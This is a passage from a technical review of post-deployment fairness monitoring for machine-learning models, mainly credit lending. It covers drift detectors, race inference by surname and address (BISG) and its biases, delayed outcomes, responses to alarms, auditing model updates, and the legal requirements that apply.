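The short baseline is a likely cause of the false alarms. With σ at about 0.05, an average of eight readings has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the slack. If the baseline average is too low by two standard errors, the CUSUM total rises by about 0.03 per window even without drift. The total would then reach the typical 6σ threshold of 0.31 in about ten windows, and each run had 12 drift-free windows after the baseline. The cohort with all the false alarms did have a lower and more variable baseline average than the cohort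 Roy and colleagues compare it with.

Seven of the eight missed shifts came from another cohort. Roy and colleagues point out that its baseline was the noisiest, so the rule gave it the highest threshold, 0.33 on average compared with 0.29 in the third cohort. The higher threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the same seven shifts went undetected at 4σ, where this cohort's threshold would have been only about 0.22. Other possible reasons are that the baseline average was too high or that the shifts were too small relative to the noise.

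Three cohorts are too few to show how often such failures would occur elsewhere, and all the patients were simulated. Roy and colleagues recommend no default threshold. They advise operators to choose a target false-alarm rate in advance, calibrate the threshold on data from the population they serve, and repeat this when the population changes. The monitor also needs data on who actually became ill, which the simulation supplied immediately.

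### Searching for the subgroup that changed

These monitors compare groups chosen in advance. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) presents DriftInspector, which instead searches for the subgroup affected by drift. It combines attributes to define subgroups, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector, and lists every one that makes up at least a set share of the training data. With that share set at 1%, it found 192,099 overlapping subgroups in a standard census dataset of 48,842 people.

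For each subgroup, DriftInspector compares the model's accuracy in a reference window with its accuracy in the current one. It divides the difference by its standard error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 5 for any subgroup. The threshold must be high because there are so many comparisons. If nothing has changed and the result is normally distributed, the chance that it lies more than 5 from zero is about 1 in 1.7 million, so 192,099 comparisons would produce about 0.1 false alarms on average.

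Giobergia and colleagues added drift to two real datasets. In the census data, they flipped the correct answers for members of a randomly chosen subgroup, and in a set of celebrity photographs they blurred the images. They compared DriftInspector with detectors that tracked only the model's overall accuracy:

| Detector | Shifts missed, census | Shifts missed, photographs | False alarms, census |
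|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 15% | 2% | 1.6% |
| ADWIN | 45% | 24% | 0% |

Nearly all the detectors found the drift when the affected subgroup made up 10% or more of the data. DriftInspector's advantage came from smaller subgroups, where a large loss of accuracy within the subgroup hardly changed overall accuracy. DriftInspector was less reliable in a separate test on artificial data with drift that affected everyone. On one of the four datasets, it raised false alarms in 45% of drift-free runs and missed 56% of the real changes.

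The search can also return a long list of related subgroups. In one run on the photographs, the subgroup the researchers had altered came only 17th, and many of those ranked above it were narrower versions of the same subgroup. Someone would still have to work out which description best fits the change.

DriftInspector needs correct answers to calculate accuracy, but the same statistic would work for approval rates, which the lender knows immediately. Giobergia and colleagues didn't test this use. With two 30-day windows, a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants would have 150 decisions in each window. Its approval rate would have to fall from 30% to about 8% for the statistic to cross the threshold of 5.

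## What can be monitored when group membership or outcomes are missing or late?

Most of the monitors described so far assume that the lender knows each applicant's group. Those that track errors also need to know who repaid. Real lenders often lack one or both, and what they can still monitor depends on which is missing:

| Measure | Needs group membership? | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes | No |
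| Overall accuracy | No | Yes, for all applicants |
| Share of approved applicants who repay, by group | Yes | Only for approved applicants |
| Equalized odds | Yes | Yes, for all applicants |

### Inferring a group from a name and address

US lenders generally may not record an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, so they and their regulators often estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live. For each group, it multiplies two numbers and then rescales the products to add up to 1:

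- Share of people with this surname who belong to the group × share of the group that lives in this neighborhood

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and that 0.3% of all group B members live in the applicant's neighborhood but only 0.1% of group A members do. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.12% for B and 0.06% for A, so the applicant has a 67% chance of belonging to group B.

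BISG assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated within a group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that relatives who share a surname and live near one another break this assumption. Despite this weakness, the method helped a US regulator support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over auto loans.

Two common methods turn these probabilities into approval rates. Hard assignment places each applicant in the group whose probability exceeds a cut-off, and leaves out applicants if no group's probability exceeds it. Meta's ad system uses this method with a cut-off of 50%, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). Weighting counts the applicant above as 0.67 of a group B member and 0.33 of a group A member.

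### How errors shrink the gap

Suppose the lender infers group membership from addresses alone. In a few districts, 60% of applicants belong to group B, and everywhere else 5% do. The lender labels everyone in those few districts as B and everyone else as A. Let q be the share of people with a given label who truly belong to that group, so q_B is 0.60 and q_A is 0.95.

If approval depends on an applicant's true group but, within each group, is the same in every district, each measured rate is a mixture of the true ones:

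- Rate among those labelled A = q_A × r_A + (1 − q_A) × r_B
- Rate among those labelled B = q_B × r_B + (1 − q_B) × r_A
- Observed gap = (q_A + q_B − 1) × true gap

If the true approval rates are 30% and 20%, the lender measures 29.5% and 24%, so a true gap of 0.10 is measured as 0.055. The true gap would have to reach 0.18 before the measured gap reached 0.10.

The smaller signal also takes longer to detect. For a moving average with an alarm threshold of 3.5 standard errors, the shortest suitable window grows from 2,860 decisions (6 days) to about 10,300 (21 days).

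Changes in q can look like changes in fairness. If more group A applicants move into the first kind of district and q_B falls to 0.50, the measured gap falls to 0.045 even though the model treats group B no better than before. A better inference method that raised q_B to 0.80 would increase the measured gap to 0.075.

A lender that knows q_A and q_B can correct the measured gap by dividing it by (q_A + q_B − 1), but this also magnifies the random error. With a 30-day window, the 95% margin would be about 0.046, compared with 0.024 if the lender knew everyone's group. The correction also requires up-to-date values of q for the lender's own applicants, and it fails if errors in the inferred groups depend on the decision.

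### When errors depend on the decision

Addresses are related to income, and income affects approval. Suppose the model treats both groups alike, but a local recession cuts the approval rate in the first kind of district from 30% to 20% for everyone. Many group B members live elsewhere, so the true gap rises only to 0.05. By inferred group, it rises to 0.10. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which group B's approval rate fell equally in all districts:

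| What happened | True gap | Hard assignment | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's approvals fell everywhere | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Everyone's approvals fell in districts labelled B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The same inference method can therefore nearly halve one measured gap and double another. Dividing by 0.55 would correct the first measurement but raise the second to 0.18.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains both kinds of error. In its most extreme example, a lender approves everyone in a rich district and no one in a poor one. The true gap in approval rates between groups is 40 percentage points, but hard assignment by district gives 100. Weighting is accurate when people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group. If group A is approved more often than group B among such people, weighting understates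 the gap.

They also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring each applicant's race only from the racial makeup of their neighborhood and comparing the results with the race applicants had reported. Hard assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at the low cut-off because two opposing errors partly cancelled out, so a low cut-off isn't reliable either.

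Xin and colleagues found a similar overstatement in car insurance. They inferred the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses and compared it with the race the voters had reported. Of those labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and of those labelled white, 86.1% were white. They then gave each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code:

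| How they measured the Black–white gap | Gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| By reported race | $2.66 |
| Expected by inferred race, from the mixing of groups alone | $1.71 |
| By inferred race | $3.42 |

Mixing alone would have shrunk the gap by about a third, but the measured gap was larger than the true one because the labelling errors were related to the premiums. It was still 31% too large after controlling for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment. Premiums and inferred race both depend heavily on location in this data, so the overstatement may be smaller for decisions that depend less on where people live.

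### Bounds on the true gap

Without further assumptions, the lender can calculate only a range for the true gap. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that more data of the same kind generally can't narrow this range to a single value. For example, if half the applicants from a district belong to group B and the lender approves half of the district's applicants, the approved applicants could include all of group B, none of it, or any share in between.

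In the lender's first case, where the measured gap is 0.055, group B's true approval rate could be between 0% and 67%, so the true gap could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.32. More informative proxies would narrow this range.

Kallus and colleagues applied their bounds to a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to infer race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero. Using income as well as county barely narrowed the range.

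We can get a single value by assuming that, among people with the same proxies, decisions are unrelated to group. Chen and colleagues note that this holds automatically if the proxies include all of the model's inputs, because the inputs determine the decision. A lender whose model uses income, debts and repayment history could therefore weight its decisions by group probabilities based on those inputs. But to estimate the probabilities, it would need data that include both the inputs and people's true groups, which census tables don't provide.

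### Volunteers and people who don't respond

The lender could instead ask applicants to report their group voluntarily, where the law allows it. At LinkedIn, about 6% of US members have reported their race or ethnicity (Osoba, He and colleagues, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, 2026). At that rate, about three group B applicants a day would report their group. With a month of these reports, the lender could measure the gap to within 0.10, about as precisely as with two days of complete data.

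People who volunteer their group may also differ from those who don't. In the earlier example, half of group B had high incomes, and the model approved 50% of high-income applicants and 10% of low-income ones. If high-income members were twice as likely to report their group, the approval rate among group B's volunteers would be 37% instead of 30%. If group A's volunteers were representative, the lender would measure a gap of −0.07 when the true gap was zero. A change test would not detect this error while it stayed constant, but a redesigned form that attracted different volunteers could cause a false alarm.

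LinkedIn tried to correct for such differences statistically. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to get right, and each new AI system would have needed its own correction. The company therefore relies mainly on BISG. It checked BISG against the self-reports, but that check measures accuracy only for members who chose to respond, who differ systematically from those who didn't.

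Missing group data can also affect the choice of a remedy for unfairness. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid some or all group labels from several remedies and checked whether the audit then recommended a different one. The recommendation changed 37% of the time, compared with 54% when the audit was rerun with complete labels, a new random seed and a new sample. Tomar kept every label for the evaluation, so the experiment doesn't measure how missing labels distort measured gaps between groups.

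### Keeping group data private

LinkedIn measures fairness without giving any one team a table of members, their estimated race and the model's results:

1. The responsible AI team computes race probabilities. The team that runs the product holds the model's results.
2. Both teams encrypt their members' identifiers in a way that lets them match records without seeing who the members are. They delete the identifiers after the match.
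3. The responsible AI team weights the results by the race probabilities and adds them up while the results are still encrypted.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals.

The responsible AI team also changes 5.3% of the self-reported labels at random, so that comparing repeated measurements can't reveal a member's answer with certainty. This probably has little effect at LinkedIn, where few members have such labels, but it can matter for a small group. If the lender had a label for everyone and changed 5% of them, about 22 group A applicants a day would be labelled B, and only 68% of those labelled B would belong to group B. A true gap of 0.10 would look like 0.067. The lender could correct for these changes because, unlike the errors in BISG, they occur at a known rate and are unrelated to the decision.

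Osoba and colleagues report no significant difference between groups in either of the two ranking systems they measured. Their test was quite lenient, because a difference counted as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals didn't overlap. For two equally precise 95% intervals, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, compared with 1.96 times in an ordinary test. The measurements also excluded members outside the US and in some US states with stricter privacy laws.

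### Outcomes that arrive late

After a model is released, outcomes are often delayed, costly or unavailable, as Dolin and colleagues note about medical AI. A lender can't avoid the delay, but it can avoid the bias that arises because defaults become known before full repayments. Suppose 10% of one-year loans default, at an even rate over the year. Three months after the lender grants 1,000 such loans, 25 have defaulted and none has reached the end of its term, so a monitor that counted only final outcomes would report a default rate of 100%.

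The lender can prevent this by counting defaults in the first 90 days of each loan and including only loans that are at least 90 days old. The newest decision in the monitor is then 90 days old, so if a data fault led the model to approve the wrong people, a 30-day window would take 120 days to fully reflect it. A 90-day default rate can also mislead if one group tends to default later than the other.

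### Outcomes seen only for approved applicants

The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate equalized odds exactly. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants from group B, the lender approved 300, of whom 270 repaid. It refused 700, of whom 330 would have repaid, so it approved 45% of those who would repay. But the lender knows only about the 270, so as far as it can tell, the figure could be anywhere from 28%, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have.

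The lender can measure the share of approved applicants in each group who repay. This would eventually reveal the earlier rise in rents, which cut the share in group B from 90% to 70%. It wouldn't reveal a change that affected only refused applicants, such as an improvement in their ability to repay.

To learn whether the applicants its model refuses would repay, the lender could approve a small random sample of them. With a sample of 2%, it would approve about 63 refused applicants from group B in 90 days. If 47% of them repaid, the lender could estimate that its model approves between about 39% and 53% of group B applicants who would repay. This estimate still wouldn't be very precise, and the lender would lose money on the sampled loans that defaulted. For the fairness calculation, it would have to count the sampled applicants as refused, because the model refused them.

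### Combining a few true outcomes with many predictions

In some applications, an operator can get true outcomes promptly but can afford only a few. For example, a company that moderates online posts could pay experts to check a small random sample every day. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation, which extends a 2022 monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses only true outcomes.

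As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the original monitor tracks risk, meaning the model's average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. If each mistake counts as 1, the risk is the error rate. The monitor works like this:

1. Before release, it estimates the normal risk from cases with known outcomes and adds a margin to get an upper bound.
2. After release, it averages the risk over all time steps so far and subtracts a margin to get a lower bound. This margin has a uniform guarantee.
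3. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerated amount.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error limits. This guarantee holds however the data change.

The new version uses a second model to predict the outcomes that nobody has checked. In its simplest form, the estimated risk at each step is:

- Predicted risk in unchecked cases + (true risk in checked cases − predicted risk in checked cases)

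Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% in the unchecked posts and 10% in the checked ones. Experts find that the true rate in the checked posts is 15%. The estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. The correction in brackets keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, because the same bias affects both sets of posts. A poor model can still make the estimate noisier, so the full method uses recent data to adjust the weight given to the predictions.

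The predictions help more when they track the truth more closely. Zhang and colleagues' experiments had one checked case for every 15 unchecked ones. At that ratio, the formula for the best weight implies that predicted losses cut the variance by 23% if their correlation with the true losses is 0.5, and by 60% if it is 0.8.

They tested the method on an image classifier with gradually increasing noise in the images, and on a language model that received harder questions from step 200 onwards:

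| Test | Risk crosses the limit | Alarm, with predictions | Alarm, true outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by about 20% for the images and 12% for the questions. Better predictors shortened it more. In the language-model test, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest predictor and at step 450 with the strongest. The default limit on the chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is too loose for many uses, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

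Both versions monitor the average risk since release, so they react slowly to a late change, as a lifetime approval rate does. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure to detect lasting deterioration. Other methods, some based on e-processes, test the current risk instead.

The method also requires the checked cases to be a random sample of current traffic. The lender can't meet this requirement because it only knows outcomes for applicants it approved months ago. If rents rose today, a model trained on old loans would keep predicting the old default rate, and the outcomes of old loans would seem to confirm it. The method is therefore better suited to an operator who can pay for true outcomes than to one who has to wait for them.

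The same correction could in principle reduce errors in inferred group membership. But a lender would need to know the true groups of a random sample of applicants, and the applicants who volunteer this information aren't a random sample.

### Detecting harm without any outcomes

Some methods do without true outcomes after release. Zhang and colleagues describe one by Schirmer and colleagues from 2025, which relies on a warning signal that the operator can compute from each input and the model, such as the model's uncertainty. Before release, the operator uses cases with known outcomes to choose a level above which the signal suggests a mistake. If each mistake counts as 1, the method then gives approximately this lower bound:

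- Error rate ≥ share of cases flagged since release − share of all cases before release that were flagged although the model was right

If the signal flags 25% of cases after release, and 8% of cases before release were false flags, the error rate after release should be at least 17%. This assumes that the share of cases flagged wrongly after release is no more than 8% plus the share in which the signal misses a real error. If a new kind of applicant made the model less certain but no less accurate, false flags could rise enough to break this assumption and cause a false alarm. The operator couldn't check the assumption without outcomes.

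The opposite problem occurs when a model becomes wrong without becoming less certain. The bound then remains valid but is too low to trigger an alarm. In the image test, this method raised no alarm during the period studied. Like other detectors that lack outcomes, it also couldn't detect the effect of higher rents on the lender's applicants. In 2024, Amoukou and colleagues proposed another method, which fills in missing outcomes from the model's own predictions. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about how well the model's probabilities match reality, and a shift in the data can undermine those assumptions.

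## What does an alarm show, and what should follow it?

A parity alarm means that the measured gap has crossed a threshold that it should rarely cross by chance. It doesn't identify the cause, and it doesn't establish that the lender has treated anyone unfairly. Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and argue that drift detection, as researchers usually define it, is ill-posed. Their argument has three premises:

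1. A detector compares samples from two windows, not the processes that produced them, so its result depends on how someone cuts the data.
2. In real data, nobody knows when the underlying process changed, so it is rarely possible to verify an alarm.
3. Models that adapt when a detector raises an alarm often do no better than models retrained on a simple schedule.

They illustrate the first premise with a stream whose average rises steadily from 0 to 10. Wherever one splits it, the averages of the two parts differ by only about 5. Similarly, if group B's approval rate fell steadily from 30% to 20% over 60 days, any split would show a fall of about five percentage points.

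Researchers often get around the second problem by checking whether a model became more accurate after it adapted to an alarm. But retraining can help even after a false alarm, and detectors that raise more alarms tend to produce better results, up to a point.

For the third premise, Gower-Winter and colleagues compared 22 methods on 11 data streams. One method, the adaptive random forest (ARF), is a collection of decision trees that uses drift detectors to decide which trees to replace. They also retrained two ordinary random forests from scratch on a schedule, usually every 50 cases. One learned only from the latest batch and the other from all past cases. ARF normally updates after every case, so they also ran it on the same schedule as the ordinary forests. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

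| Stream | Latest batch | All past cases | ARF, same schedule | ARF, every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 81.9 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Forest cover | 78.1 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 89.4 |
| Insects, abrupt change | 69.8 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 71.4 |
| Insects, incremental change | 58.4 | 55.0 | 56.8 | 58.7 |
| Keystroke | 81.7 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 87.4 |
| Luxembourg | 93.9 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| MIRS | 73.9 | 78.9 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
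| Weather | 72.1 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Ozone | 91.6 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Rialto | 80.3 | 81.3 | 63.3 | 72.8 |
| Yoga | 62.9 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

On the same schedule, one of the two ordinary forests beat ARF on every stream, and the forest trained on all past cases beat it on eight. When ARF could update after every case, it had the best median rank of all 22 methods, but a method without a detector came first on eight streams.

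Detectors did help simpler models such as Naive Bayes, which had a median rank of 17 on its own, 12 with scheduled resets and 9 with the best detector. The results don't suggest that operators can ignore drift. A forest trained only on the first 100 cases was right 14.2% of the time on the Rialto stream, compared with about 80% for the retrained forests.

### Retraining a model and warning people

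This is a good argument against using a detector only to decide when to retrain, at least where outcomes arrive quickly and retraining takes little work. But the lender's outcomes arrive slowly, and it has to validate every new model. The experiments also measured accuracy, not fairness, and some updates to the veterans' surgical models widened gaps between groups.

The argument is much weaker against using alarms to warn people. None of the experiments included a person who could investigate an alarm and repair a fault. If a data feed breaks, scheduled retraining would fit the model to the broken data. The lender can also check some possible causes, such as whether it lost applicants' income data on a particular Tuesday.

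Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that detection has the wrong purpose, though it isn't pointless, and they call for methods that show where and how data changed. Because of their point about windows, an alarm should list the two periods it compared, and whoever investigates should check whether the change also appears with other start and end dates.

### Finding the cause

A parity gap can widen for several reasons, and the lender can check for each:

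| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Data or logging fault | Compare logged features with the original applications, and look for missing or outdated values | The gap shrinks when the lender re-scores the applications with corrected features |
| Model or threshold update | Run the old and new versions on the same applications | The two versions produce different gaps |
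| New applicant mix | Reweight each group's recent applicants to match its old mix of incomes and debts | The gap returns to its old level |
| Season | Score the same weeks from earlier years with the current model | A similar gap appears each year |
| People responding to the model | Compare repeat applications from the same people, before and after they could have learned what the model rewards | Their reported features move towards what the model rewards, more in one group than in the other |

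Seasonal patterns and people's responses to the model also change the mix of applicants, so reweighting may close the gap in those cases too. The lender can check the time of year and look at repeat applications to help tell these causes apart. It should also confirm that it still assigns applicants to groups in the same way.

The first step after an alarm should be to look for data faults, because they can look like the other causes. In the earlier example, group B's approval rate fell because a large employer closed. If instead no one's income had changed, but a fault had recorded half of group B's high-income applicants as low-income, the log could look the same, and reweighting would wrongly attribute the gap to a new applicant mix. Only a comparison with the original applications would reveal the fault.

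Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They estimated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, without recent outcomes. When customers' behaviour had really changed, reweighting gave an average error of 0.01. When a failed join between two databases had replaced half the customers' activity figures with zeros, the error was 0.16. Assuming that performance hadn't changed would have given an error of 0.09.

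Their remedy is to record how the system produced each feature, for example whether a join succeeded and how old the data were. An engineer can then reproduce a fault on older cases with known outcomes and estimate how much a repair would help. In a 12-week simulation with five faults, the size of a fault did not reliably indicate its importance. In week 6, a failed join affected many customers, but repairing it would have helped little, while a changed payment code did much more damage. In week 12, restoring up-to-date activity data would even have lowered the F1 score.

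Leest and colleagues planted these faults themselves, so the results don't show how easily engineers would identify real ones. The lender's task is easier for parity because it can re-score applications with corrected features and recalculate the gap without waiting for repayments.

### Are unequal approval rates unfair?

Suppose the lender finds no fault, and group B's approval rate fell because its applicants' incomes fell. Supporters and critics of demographic parity have long disagreed about whether such a gap is a problem.

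Critics object that parity ignores relevant differences between applicants. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would have a parity gap of 0.20. The lender could close this gap only by refusing people who would repay or lending to people who would default. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, quote the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who accepts parity in some applications but calls any paper that adopts it as a general measure "fundamentally flawed".

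Some philosophers agree that fairness allows unequal rates. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes the debate, Hedden holds that the only statistical requirement of fairness is that a given risk score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. Eva argues that treating two groups as equally risky is unfair if one is in fact riskier.

Defenders reply that both the circumstances and the way lenders measure them may reflect past discrimination. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish the two with a lending example from Reuben Binns, in which women have worse repayment records than men:

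- Lenders may have been more lenient when men paid late. Women who are just as reliable then have worse credit histories, which is measurement bias.
- Women may be more likely to be single parents and so find repayment harder. The records are then accurate, but the circumstances behind them may be unjust.

In the second case, refusing more women could add to an existing injustice. An abstract from the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) calls this compounding injustice, which means using the results of past injustice to justify a further disadvantage. Foulds and Pan add that predicting an outcome and making a decision are different tasks, so an accurate prediction does not necessarily determine which decision is fair.

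But past injustice doesn't always justify equal rates. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a severe disorder that is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A treatment prevents the disorder but causes migraines. If doctors could predict the disorder perfectly, treating both groups at the same rate would benefit no one, because it would mean either withholding treatment from people who need it or giving migraines to people who would never get the disorder.

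Hertweck and colleagues also argue that equal rates can be fair even without past injustice. After a flood, sending rescue drones where they would save the most people might give residents of a dense city ten times the chance of rescue that suburban residents have. If one group happens to live mostly in the suburbs, the researchers think its members have a claim to a more equal chance. They concede that this example is less conclusive and that the number of lives saved also matters.

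Lending partly resembles the medical case, since a loan can harm a borrower who defaults. But repayment models are far from perfect, so some people who are refused loans would have repaid them and have good reason to object. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) suggests that enforcing parity might make sense if unjust circumstances caused the differences between groups and the intervention at least does not harm the disadvantaged group. For a lender, the second condition means checking whether the extra borrowers can repay.

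### Parity among similar applicants

Conditional parity, a partial compromise, requires equal approval rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as having an excellent credit history. The gap that opened when the employer closed disappears under this measure because approval rates are equal within each income band.

Someone still has to decide which differences are relevant. If group B's incomes are low because of discrimination, conditioning on income removes the effect of that discrimination from the measure. The more features the lender conditions on, the less the measure can detect. A model that doesn't use group membership will always meet conditional parity if the lender conditions on every input, because it makes the same decision for everyone with the same inputs.

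Conditioning also makes the measurement less precise. After the employer closes, a two-day window contains about 25 high-income applicants from group B, so the lender can measure the gap in that band only to within 0.20. It could report both the overall gap, which shows how the groups' chances differ, and the conditional gaps, which help explain why.

### How a response changes the data

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes the model was meant to predict. Researchers call this performativity. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) cites an alert system that led doctors to order antibiotics more often and sooner.

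Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to need readmission, and 40 of them would return without extra care. If follow-up appointments prevent half of those readmissions, only 20 return. The model's measured precision falls from 40% to 20%, although its warnings are as good as before. Davis and colleagues observed a similar ambiguity at Vanderbilt, where readmissions may have begun to fall relative to a model's predictions. This could have meant that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate.

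*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to monitor such a model in 12 simulated settings. A monitor that ignored the effect of follow-ups was the fastest to detect a decline that affected all patients, partly because the follow-ups had already lowered the measured precision. In other settings it was among the slowest.

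Assigning follow-ups at random, with known probabilities, removes this bias, but it sped up detection only when the change affected outcomes under follow-up, which doctors chose less often in ordinary care. The most sensitive valid method checked whether the model's predictions had become overconfident in any of several subgroups. It worked about as well without random assignment, but then the records must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

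Human review after an alarm can similarly hide a parity gap in the model's decisions. Suppose the model approves 10 of 50 group B applicants a day, and after an alarm, the lender's staff review the refusals and approve five more. The gap in final decisions returns to zero, but the gap in the model's decisions is still 0.10. The lender therefore needs to log both the model's decision and the final one, or it won't know what would happen if the reviews stopped.

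The reviews also affect later outcomes. If 90% of the applicants approved by the model repay, but only 70% of those approved by staff do, the group's repayment rate falls to 83%, which could look like concept drift. Retraining on such data can make matters worse. Davis and colleagues warn that updates may remove useful signals. In the hospital example, a new model could learn that the flagged patients rarely return and stop recommending the follow-ups that kept them well.

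### Choosing a response

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | After almost any alarm | The harm continues in the meantime |
| Change the threshold | The scores are still reliable, but the cut-off excludes too many people | The gap may not close |
| Retrain | The link between features and outcomes has changed, and the lender has good recent outcomes | The new model may have a different gap |
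| Withdraw | The harm is serious and a repair would take too long | The replacement may be worse |

Lowering the threshold for everyone can leave the gap in approval rates unchanged. Suppose it raises approval from 50% to 60% among high-income applicants and from 10% to 20% among low-income applicants. After the fall in group B's incomes, the approval rates would be 40% in group A and 30% in group B. The gap would still be 0.10, though the ratio of group B's rate to group A's would improve from 0.67 to 0.75. A separate threshold for group B could close the gap, but Foulds and Pan note that using different criteria for different groups can have legal implications.

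Instead of retraining a model, an operator can recalibrate it, which keeps the model but adjusts its predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes. Davis and colleagues point out that retraining can overfit recent data and may do no better than recalibration, especially for small organisations. Licences for commercial models may forbid both, in which case the operator can only wait for the vendor to update the model or stop using it.

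Davis and colleagues say it is an open question when a change in fairness justifies pausing a model. A useful test is to compare the model with whatever would replace it. Before going back to an older model or to manual decisions, the lender can try that alternative on the same recent applications and compare the fairness gaps.

### Did the update reduce the gap?

Comparing the gap before and after an update can be misleading, because the applicants may have changed as well. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, instead run the updated model and the unchanged original on the same new cases, none of which the developers used for training or for deciding when to update. For each type of error, they calculate:

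- Change in disparity = average over all periods of (size of the updated model's gap − size of the original model's gap)

A negative result means that updating reduced the disparity. The lender could do the same with approval rates.

Running both models on the same applicants can also make the comparison more precise, because applicants on whom the models agree don't affect the change in a group's approval rate. Suppose the old model approves 20% of group B applicants, and an update reverses refusals for 8% of the group and approvals for 2%, raising the rate to 26%. With 1,500 applicants, the lender could measure this six-point rise to within 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 points if it ran each model on a different set of 1,500.

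As explained earlier, the estimated size of a gap is biased upwards when the true gap is small, and this can bias the comparison too. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of five points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the estimated increase averages only about three points. Averaging over ten periods reduces the noise but not the bias. The lender can avoid this bias by comparing signed gaps, but it must then check whether the gap has reversed direction.

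The method for calculating the confidence interval matters too. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits of true positive rates and counted a change as real only if the whole interval lay more than half a percentage point from zero. They compared two intervals of equal width, both calculated from the same bootstrap samples. The percentile interval spans the middle 95% of the bootstrap results, and the basic interval reflects that range around the original estimate.

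| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic interval led to nearly five times as many correct conclusions, but about one in ten of its conclusions was wrong, compared with one in 27 for the percentile interval. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that disparity had fallen when it hadn't. These figures come from one simulated setting, and neither interval was consistently better across the settings tested. An operator that wants to show its update worked should therefore choose the method and the smallest meaningful change before seeing the results.

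Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's error rates, because a gap can narrow when one group's results get worse. In their census data on employment, updating the model reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points when every record counted equally, but the false positive rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher than under the original model. When they weighted the records by the number of people each represented, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. The lender could likewise close its gap of 0.10 by cutting group A's approval rate to 20%, without approving more applicants from group B.

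## What do laws and settlements require after release?

Few laws make an operator keep measuring differences between groups after release, and fewer say how large a difference is too large. The table compares four sets of rules with one court settlement:

| Regime | Who measures | What | How often | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Selection rates in hiring, by sex and race | Yearly | None | Fines for skipping the audit, not for its result |
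| US four-fifths rule | The employer | Selection rates in hiring, by sex and race | At least yearly | Ratio of 0.8 | Possible evidence of discrimination |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No one | No comparison of groups | Never | None | State enforcement over missing notices or reviews |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for lending and hiring | The developer | Performance over the system's lifetime | Under the developer's own plan | None | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
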